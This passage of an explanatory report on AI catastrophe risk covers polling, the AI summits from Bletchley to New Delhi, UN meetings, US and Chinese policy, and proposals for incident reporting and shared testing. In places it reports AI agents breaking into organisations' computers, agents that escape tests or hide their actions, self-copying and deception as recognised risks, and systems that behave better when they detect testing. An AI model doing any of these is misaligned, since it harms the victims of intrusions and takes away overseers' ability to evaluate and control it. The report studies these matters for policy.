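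This fits what researchers have found about disasters and policy, but it is weak evidence. The groups were small, Engagious gives no numbers, and nobody randomly assigned participants to the scripts. The second script also differed in other ways, admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction and calling AI dehumanising where the first had said it made people dumber. A third script, arguing for rapid development, did badly, but Engagious considered its arguments weak, and a company's advertising agency would probably have written better ones.

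In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men raised a problem that governments also face, which is that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, despite the difficulty of that solution.

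Randomised experiments are better evidence of what a message does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing different groups headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which counts against a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

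A change of opinion measured a few minutes after someone reads a headline may not last. During the 2006 election campaign, Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize where and when some of his television advertisements ran. Support for Perry rose strongly where they ran, but most of the gain disappeared within a week. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people and found that the average initial effect on voting intentions was less than one percentage point.

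People are less familiar with AI catastrophe than with candidates for office, so a first message about it could have a larger effect, though the effect could fade just as fast. The incident story looks more promising than the executives' warnings, partly because further incidents would repeat it without anyone paying for airtime. Before relying on it, campaigners would need to show each message to a randomly assigned group and question the same people again some weeks later.

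### Is opinion dividing by party?

For several years AI was one of the few subjects American parties didn't fight over. Since 2023 about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about it, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way. Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, likewise found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI.

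More recent polls show larger gaps, though the size depends on the question.

| Question | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | March and April | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov (2026)) | May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June and July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
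| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | September | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Pause AI development (The Express Tribune) | September | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |

The widest division is over how serious the risks are. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*.

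In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller gave the standard explanation for such splits. He argued that most people know little about most issues and take their lead from politicians they trust. When both parties' leaders agree, the public tends to agree, and when they disagree, voters who follow politics closely are the first to divide. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction, so Zaller's theory would predict roughly what YouGov found, with liberals growing more alarmed and conservatives' views staying the same.

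American opinion on climate change followed the same pattern. In the late 1990s, slightly under half of Republicans and of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, while the Republican figure had slipped to around two-fifths, as Dunlap and McCright showed that year. The gap opened mainly because more Democrats became convinced.

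But the parties are still fairly close on what to do about AI. Most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate it. The share who think so rose from 53% to 58% between Annenberg's two surveys, although a change of that size among about 500 people could be due to chance. In all 50 states, more people fear too little regulation than too much, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* (2026), which cites Stanford's latest AI Index. A day or two after Trump ridiculed the idea that AI would destroy humanity, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that it would.

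Americans are dividing over how dangerous AI is, but much less over whether to regulate it. If Republican leaders began treating safety rules as a Democratic cause, their voters would probably follow, as they did on climate change. The 2026 polls give those leaders little reason to do this.

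## What governments have said and signed

Since November 2023, governments have adopted joint texts at four large AI summits. The first and last are the only ones that both the United States and China signed. Governments agreed in the first that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the last consists mostly of promises to share AI's benefits.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park within a year of ChatGPT's release. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It mentioned misuse, especially in cyberattacks and biotechnology, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do things their makers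 didn't want.

The United States and China agreed in writing in 2023 that the danger is real, but they agreed to do very little about it. Each country would write policies to suit its own circumstances, scientists would study the risks together, and governments would "encourage" developers to be open about their plans.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific warnings of the series. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers recognised that an AI system could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out, before the following summit in France,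 the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. China signed neither text. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

Governments adopted no thresholds at the Paris summit. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay for the London defence think tank RUSI, the French renamed the event the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment, and researchers presented their work on security threats in nearby hotels. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In their final statement of February 2025, governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention catastrophic harm. Sixty-one governments, including China and India, signed it,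 according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided hard questions about national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to language about diversity and inclusion. *The Times* reported that the Americans had also insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's effect on the environment and the United Nations. The French kept the environment and the UN in the statement, but it did not mention existential risk.

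A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration on AI, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. They fall under seven headings, and Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists wider access to AI, economic growth, science and training among them. The heading closest to safety is "secure and trusted" AI.

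| Summit | On catastrophic risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or from problems of control | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe" risks, with thresholds to follow | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general heading on secure and trusted AI | Signed | Signed |

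The table does not prove that governments stopped believing in the danger, because the host largely decides what a summit is about. Britain wanted to discuss safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted to promote its own technology industry and wider access to AI. It is also easier to get 86 countries to sign a text that asks for nothing they dislike. But the American government did change. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump replaced him three weeks before the Paris summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, notes that the United States did not back that year's International AI Safety Report, and calls a global treaty on AI "a distant dream".

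### The United Nations

The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI forum at which all 193 member states met with companies, academics and campaigners. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about economic growth and getting people to use AI.

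Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants thought the Geneva meeting gave poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the meeting abstract. The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

The UN Security Council has more power, because it can impose obligations on every member state unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. It first discussed AI in July 2023, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The Chinese delegate feared that AI could become a "runaway horse", while the American delegate worried more about censorship and repression. In September 2025 members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national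 rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. At that meeting, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI.

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, justified the subject by arguing that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, germs and chemicals. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He said the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then", though the United Nations' first attempt to regulate the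 atom, in 1946, failed.

The heads of two competing companies then asked governments to restrain their industry. Sam Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their requests in more detail. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep those systems safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast way to report incidents. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and wanted ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do.

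Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported that the two Chinese companies were also expected to speak. But Xinhua's Chinese-language report names only four invited speakers: Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. If that list is complete, Chinese diplomats heard American executives, but no Chinese ones, say that the technology was dangerous.

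Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster. He promised to put a single set of global standards at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for international cooperation and for giving development and safety equal weight. Russia's delegate said that human control over AI was essential but that each state should decide how to ensure it. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The meeting was a briefing, so members did not have to vote.

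Kratsios gave essentially the same answer as he had a year earlier. Between the two meetings, AI agents had broken into the systems of several organisations and the UN's panel had warned about loss of control, but neither changed the American position on international rules.

The number of governments that talk about AI has changed much more. In that week's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. This creates some common knowledge, since each government has now heard most of the others raise the subject. But many of the speakers were asking for a share of AI's benefits, so the count doesn't measure how many were afraid of it.

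### Agreements without the superpowers

Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They referred to the summer's break-ins and called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signatories.

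The Call makes requests, mostly of companies and of the UN's members as a whole. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which followed on 9 November, goes further because its signatories promise to act themselves. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies are not among them. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to misuse and loss of control, and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

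They also committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. The commitment is only as strict as those standards, so it adds little for an American company at home unless the American government sets a standard.

The official versions of the Paris Call differ on one important word, "verification". In the version on the Canadian website, the signatories agree on the need for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, also includes verification in that list. The difference may only be an editing slip, but verification was one of the hardest issues in nuclear arms control.

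The signatories cite several earlier efforts, including the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The process is named after the city where G7 leaders met in May 2023, not for the bomb's effect on opinion. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were invited when the G7 met at Évian in June 2026, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues.

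### The American position

Trump's language about AI changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Eight days later he told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). But on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

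Over about ten weeks, the president went from dismissing the danger to accepting that AI needs some management. His policy changed much less. Guardrails without robust regulation would be roughly what he had already put in place with an executive order in June. That order set up a secret process for identifying the most powerful models and asked their developers to let the government see them up to 30 days before release. Companies may refuse, and the order explicitly rules out any licensing requirement.

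His administration has given several reasons for resisting international rules, including the race with China and the value of the technology, which Kratsios told the Security Council the United States wanted to share with its allies. It also distrusts the bodies that would make the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, said that international organisations had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had influenced those organisations' standards.

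The distrust of China is reasonable, because a treaty that the United States obeyed and China secretly broke could leave Americans worse off, as in the stag hunt. That risk is a reason to require good verification in a treaty, but American officials have objected to global governance in general.

Governments are more willing to act on narrower dangers. A US government centre has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. But in June 2026 he signed a memorandum ordering national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

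A foreign government would find it hard to predict what the United States will do about AI. Trump said four quite different things about it in ten weeks, and his predecessor had agreed at Bletchley that it could cause a catastrophe. Beijing might sensibly doubt that the United States will hold back, whatever he says next.

### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders have been more consistent in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promoted China's commitment to sharing access to AI. Reuters described the speech as a pitch to lead a new global AI order. Xi repeated in Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

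At the same conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the previous year's conference. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, not as a body that inspects AI laboratories. It gives China an institution of its own, as Pax Silica does for the United States. Pax Silica is a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

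In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong reported that month that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

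Such statements can be read cynically, because China has much less computing power than the United States and would benefit if everyone slowed down. The Soviet Union likewise proposed a ban on atomic weapons in 1946, when only the Americans had any. But *Qiushi* exists mainly to tell party officials what the leadership thinks, and a warning meant only to embarrass Washington would more naturally appear in an English-language newspaper. The essay is therefore better evidence of real concern than a speech at the United Nations, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

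Chinese regulators are moving in the same direction. On 14 September they released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. In November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such laws would bind Chinese companies, but other countries could not tell from them whether the companies, or the Chinese armed forces, were complying.

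### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China have talked directly about AI since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a joint statement like the one Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. The 2024 agreement covers only one use of AI, though a mistake in that use would have enormous consequences.

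Trump and Xi went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account of the summit gave few details. Before the summit, economic officials from both countries had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

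An AI channel could be useful in the same way as the hotline of 1963, its closest precedent. If Chinese engineers found an American AI agent inside a power company's computers, their government would want to know at once whether Washington had sent it. A quick and truthful denial might prevent retaliation, but the Chinese government would have to believe it, and a hotline can't guarantee that.

The two rival governments reached the agreement two months after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The summer's break-ins may well have helped by giving both governments a concrete example of what they might need to discuss. The agreement is small and doesn't limit what either country may build.

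### Access before limits

Most countries have no frontier AI companies to restrain. Their governments worry more about being left behind, or about depending on systems that Americans or Chinese control. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Global Dialogue should discuss. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with things like training, computing power and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

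The same priority appears in many other places. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of making AI more affordable and accessible, so that every country could develop and use it for its own citizens. A new AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together technology executives and the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo, chose to focus first on the 2.2 billion people still offline. In 2024, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which passed without a vote.

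Washington and Beijing are competing for these governments' support by offering access to their technology. While China was gathering members for its new organisation, the United States persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement on AI's opportunities. The statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, favours an approach that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation". A country that wants chips from one power or cheap models from the other has little reason to annoy either by demanding limits on AI.

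But countries that want access to AI can also support limits on it. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, which asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands signed it too, three months after joining Pax Silica. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar bargain, but there the countries that wanted access promised not to build nuclear weapons. With AI, the countries asking for access have little to give up, and the restraint would have to come mainly from the two powers offering access.

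### Shared words and binding rules

The table compares what governments have said with what any of them must do.

| Proposition | Who has stated it | Who is bound by it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits should reach every country | Nearly all governments, including the US and China | Nobody |
| The most capable AI could cause a catastrophe | The US (under Biden), China, the EU and Britain, at Bletchley | Developers that sell in the EU must assess and reduce such risks |
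| Humans must keep control of AI | China, Russia and the signatories of the Call for Control; the US and China jointly, on using nuclear weapons | Nobody, as a general rule between countries |
| Nobody should use AI to make biological weapons | The US and most others, in Seoul or at the UN | Nearly every country, under older treaties |
| Governments should tell one another about serious AI incidents | The US and China to each other, and the signatories of the Call for Control | Nobody, though the EU makes companies report to its regulators |
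| Frontier AI needs common international rules | China, France and Britain; the US is opposed, and Russia wants national control | Nobody |

The EU has done the most to turn the Bletchley warning into law. In the preamble to its 2024 AI Act, legislators repeated the phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" almost word for word. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce any risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but not to models that governments use only for military or national security purposes. A company could also keep a dangerous model out of Europe and continue developing it elsewhere. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act by 16 months.

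The United States has no comparable federal law. California passed one in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, but a U.S. state can't sign a treaty with China. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, is mainly about human rights and democracy, and it lets countries exempt their national security activities.

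Governments may eventually accept binding rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of discussion, according to *The Science Diplomat*. They gave experts two years for the work and did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed working towards a nonbinding agreement.

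Biological weapons are the danger that existing law covers best, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans them whatever tools people use to make them, including AI. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also requires every country to stop terrorists from getting such weapons. Amodei's narrow agreement would therefore add to obligations that the United States and China already have. But the convention still has no inspectors, and neither text was written with AI developers in mind.

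## Proposals for building agreement before a catastrophe

The United States rejects global rules for AI, and China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' models, so a comprehensive treaty is unlikely soon. Many people who want agreement therefore propose smaller steps that rivals could take while they still distrust each other. Some of these steps have already begun, mostly among allies.

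### Scientists from rival countries

In 2023 senior computer scientists from China and the West met in Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They met again in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Like the Pugwash scientists during the Cold War, they speak only for themselves. If a Chinese diplomat warns about AI, an American official may suspect a ploy to slow American companies down. The same warning is harder to dismiss when leading scientists from both sides have agreed on its wording.

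In Beijing the scientists proposed that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these red lines. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

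It is hard to tell whether these meetings have influenced governments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit named some of the same dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission. But they could have learned of those dangers from the same research the scientists had read, and China did not sign the Seoul text. Pugwash is only a moderately encouraging precedent, because its influence on Soviet leaders is still in doubt.

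The dialogues' main weakness is that scientists who doubt the danger have little reason to attend. The statements show that some eminent people in both countries are worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree. The organisers could invite well-known sceptics from each country and look for measures they would also accept. A short list of such measures would probably persuade a minister more than another strong warning would.

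### Agreeing for different reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases in which people accept the same measure for different reasons, without trying to settle whose are right. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who had taken part in an earlier UNESCO study of human rights, recalled a colleague explaining that they all agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

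In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI. They wanted researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable systems to back some of the same policies. They thought such agreements suit cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody can settle the theoretical dispute soon. Governments' disagreement about extinction risk from AI seems to meet both conditions. However, Stix and Maas were writing about researchers who broadly want the same thing, while rival governments may want to harm each other.

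The United States and China have already reached an agreement of this kind. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported talks on AI safety because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. Neither side has to believe that AI could cause extinction to think the talks worthwhile. The two governments even use different names for the talks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

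Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement can break down when a new case makes the parties' different reasons for agreeing matter. It can also be too vague to require anything. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The wording might allow an officer to approve a computer's choice of target in two seconds.

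### Reporting incidents, for three different reasons

Governments could probably support incident reporting for a wider range of reasons than any other measure. They could promise to warn one another when they learn that an AI agent has entered someone else's computers without permission. If an agent escaped from a company's test and got into the computers of a foreign port, any government that learned of it would have 24 hours to warn the others.

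A government worried about loss of control would want to know whether an escaped agent had ignored instructions or hidden what it was doing. One escape might result from careless engineering, but ten similar escapes from different companies would suggest a fault in how developers train agents. Reports would let the government notice such a pattern.

A government worried about cyberattacks would want to fix the flaw the agent had used and rule out an attack by a hostile state, whatever the agent was trying to do. Retaliation would be less likely if the developer's government admitted the accident quickly.

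A third government might worry mostly about foreign dominance, because its banks and hospitals depend on American or Chinese companies' AI, which it can't inspect. Reports would give it information about those products that it couldn't otherwise demand.

| | Loss of control | Cyberattacks | Foreign dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it most wants in a report | A record of the agent's actions and how developers trained it | The flaw, and a list of the computers affected | The same details as the great powers get, at the same time |
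| What it may not want to share | Its own companies' training methods | Flaws that its own spies use | Weaknesses in its own networks |
| Reports of near misses | Essential | Useful only if they reveal a flaw | Welcome from foreign companies |

These governments could agree on a rule that describes what happened without explaining why. An engineer can usually tell from a computer's records that an agent entered it without permission. A rule about "losing control" would restart last summer's argument over whether poor security or agents with goals of their own caused the break-ins.

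*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI with disease. The rules for reporting outbreaks show how a reporting threshold can work. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an unusual outbreak, such as whether it is serious and whether it could spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause.

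Experience with the same rules also shows why countries might stay silent. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. Likewise, if a government reported an AI escape, foreign customers might drop its companies' products. An AI agreement would work better if governments also promised not to punish countries for prompt reports, though that promise would be hard to enforce after a serious incident.

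The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September is the closest that rivals have come to this scheme. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it could work without strategic trust because it only requires both sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Lim and Kok (2026) quote him in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, but also note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In mid-November 2026, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

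Lim and Kok report that companies are also missing from the arrangement. This gap is serious because a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed or disclosed. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An international promise to report incidents therefore depends on national laws that make companies keep good records and report to their own governments.

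António Guterres wants more openness about near misses too. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop, within a year, an international framework for managing AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Aviation offers a good precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. AI companies might be more honest with a body that can't fine them.

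Aviation also shows how rivals could investigate an incident together. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built it may send experts. The investigation's official purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. After an AI incident, investigators from the victim's country and the developer's country could examine the same records. Chatham House recommends joint findings on who or what caused a crisis, because the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 divided countries and fed conspiracy theories.

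Secrecy would be the main obstacle. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union secretly recovered the flight recorders, and Russia did not reveal this until 1992. Governments would be at least as secretive about a military AI agent. The first agreements would probably have to cover only civilian systems, as aviation rules largely do, and would therefore leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

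### Tests that both sides trust

Shared testing could give governments evidence earlier than incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. It might also bring their estimates of the danger closer together. At present, a government can suspect that a rival chose easy test questions to make its system look safe, or frightening ones to justify new rules.

The superpowers had a similar problem with nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited their underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the Americans suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit and did not ratify the treaty. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The two sides then negotiated better verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

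In an AI version, both sides could first agree on the test and the equipment. The developer wouldn't see the questions early, and the foreign testers would get the results but not a copy of the model. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole model, could later help show whether the developer had released the same system that was tested. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

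Allies have tried parts of this. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint trial in November 2024, and a larger group tested AI agents together in 2025. China doesn't belong to their network. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. They nearly agreed to do something similar in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

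Testing a rival's models without its participation doesn't build much trust. In September 2025 the US government published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, concluding that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation may have been accurate, but Chinese officials had no part in it and little reason to accept it.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because the scientists of 1988 were measuring the size of an explosion, which doesn't change when someone is watching. Some AI systems can tell when they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. Testers from both countries could therefore find no problems in a dangerous system, leaving both sides wrongly confident in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists secure testing facilities as a subject for research, which suggests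 that specialists have much left to develop. For now, shared tests would be more useful for assessing the risk of misuse, because testers can check whether a system helps with a specific dangerous task.

### Treaties, red lines and triggers drafted in advance

If a test or an incident revealed a grave danger, governments would have to decide very quickly how to respond. Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Negotiators would settle the main obligations and technical terms in advance, build the text from parts that could suit different crises, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it. Countries could take part without committing to anything yet, which should make drafting easier.

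Chatham House's main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. These gases had replaced CFCs and don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Governments had proposed texts years before they could agree, and the existing drafts sped up the process once governments were ready. The agreement came about without a crisis, and an important step was a June 2013 deal between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to work together on reducing the gases. The case supports early drafting, but it suggests that a bargain between two powers may matter more than a disaster in getting a draft adopted.

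A draft treaty can also put off the hardest questions. Chatham House would leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text, but the 1946 talks failed on those questions. A ready text would save negotiators months of work on definitions, but it wouldn't make China admit inspectors.

Red lines are simpler because each prohibits a particular use or behaviour. In September 2025, former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers. The Chinese AI company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has signed too. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December.

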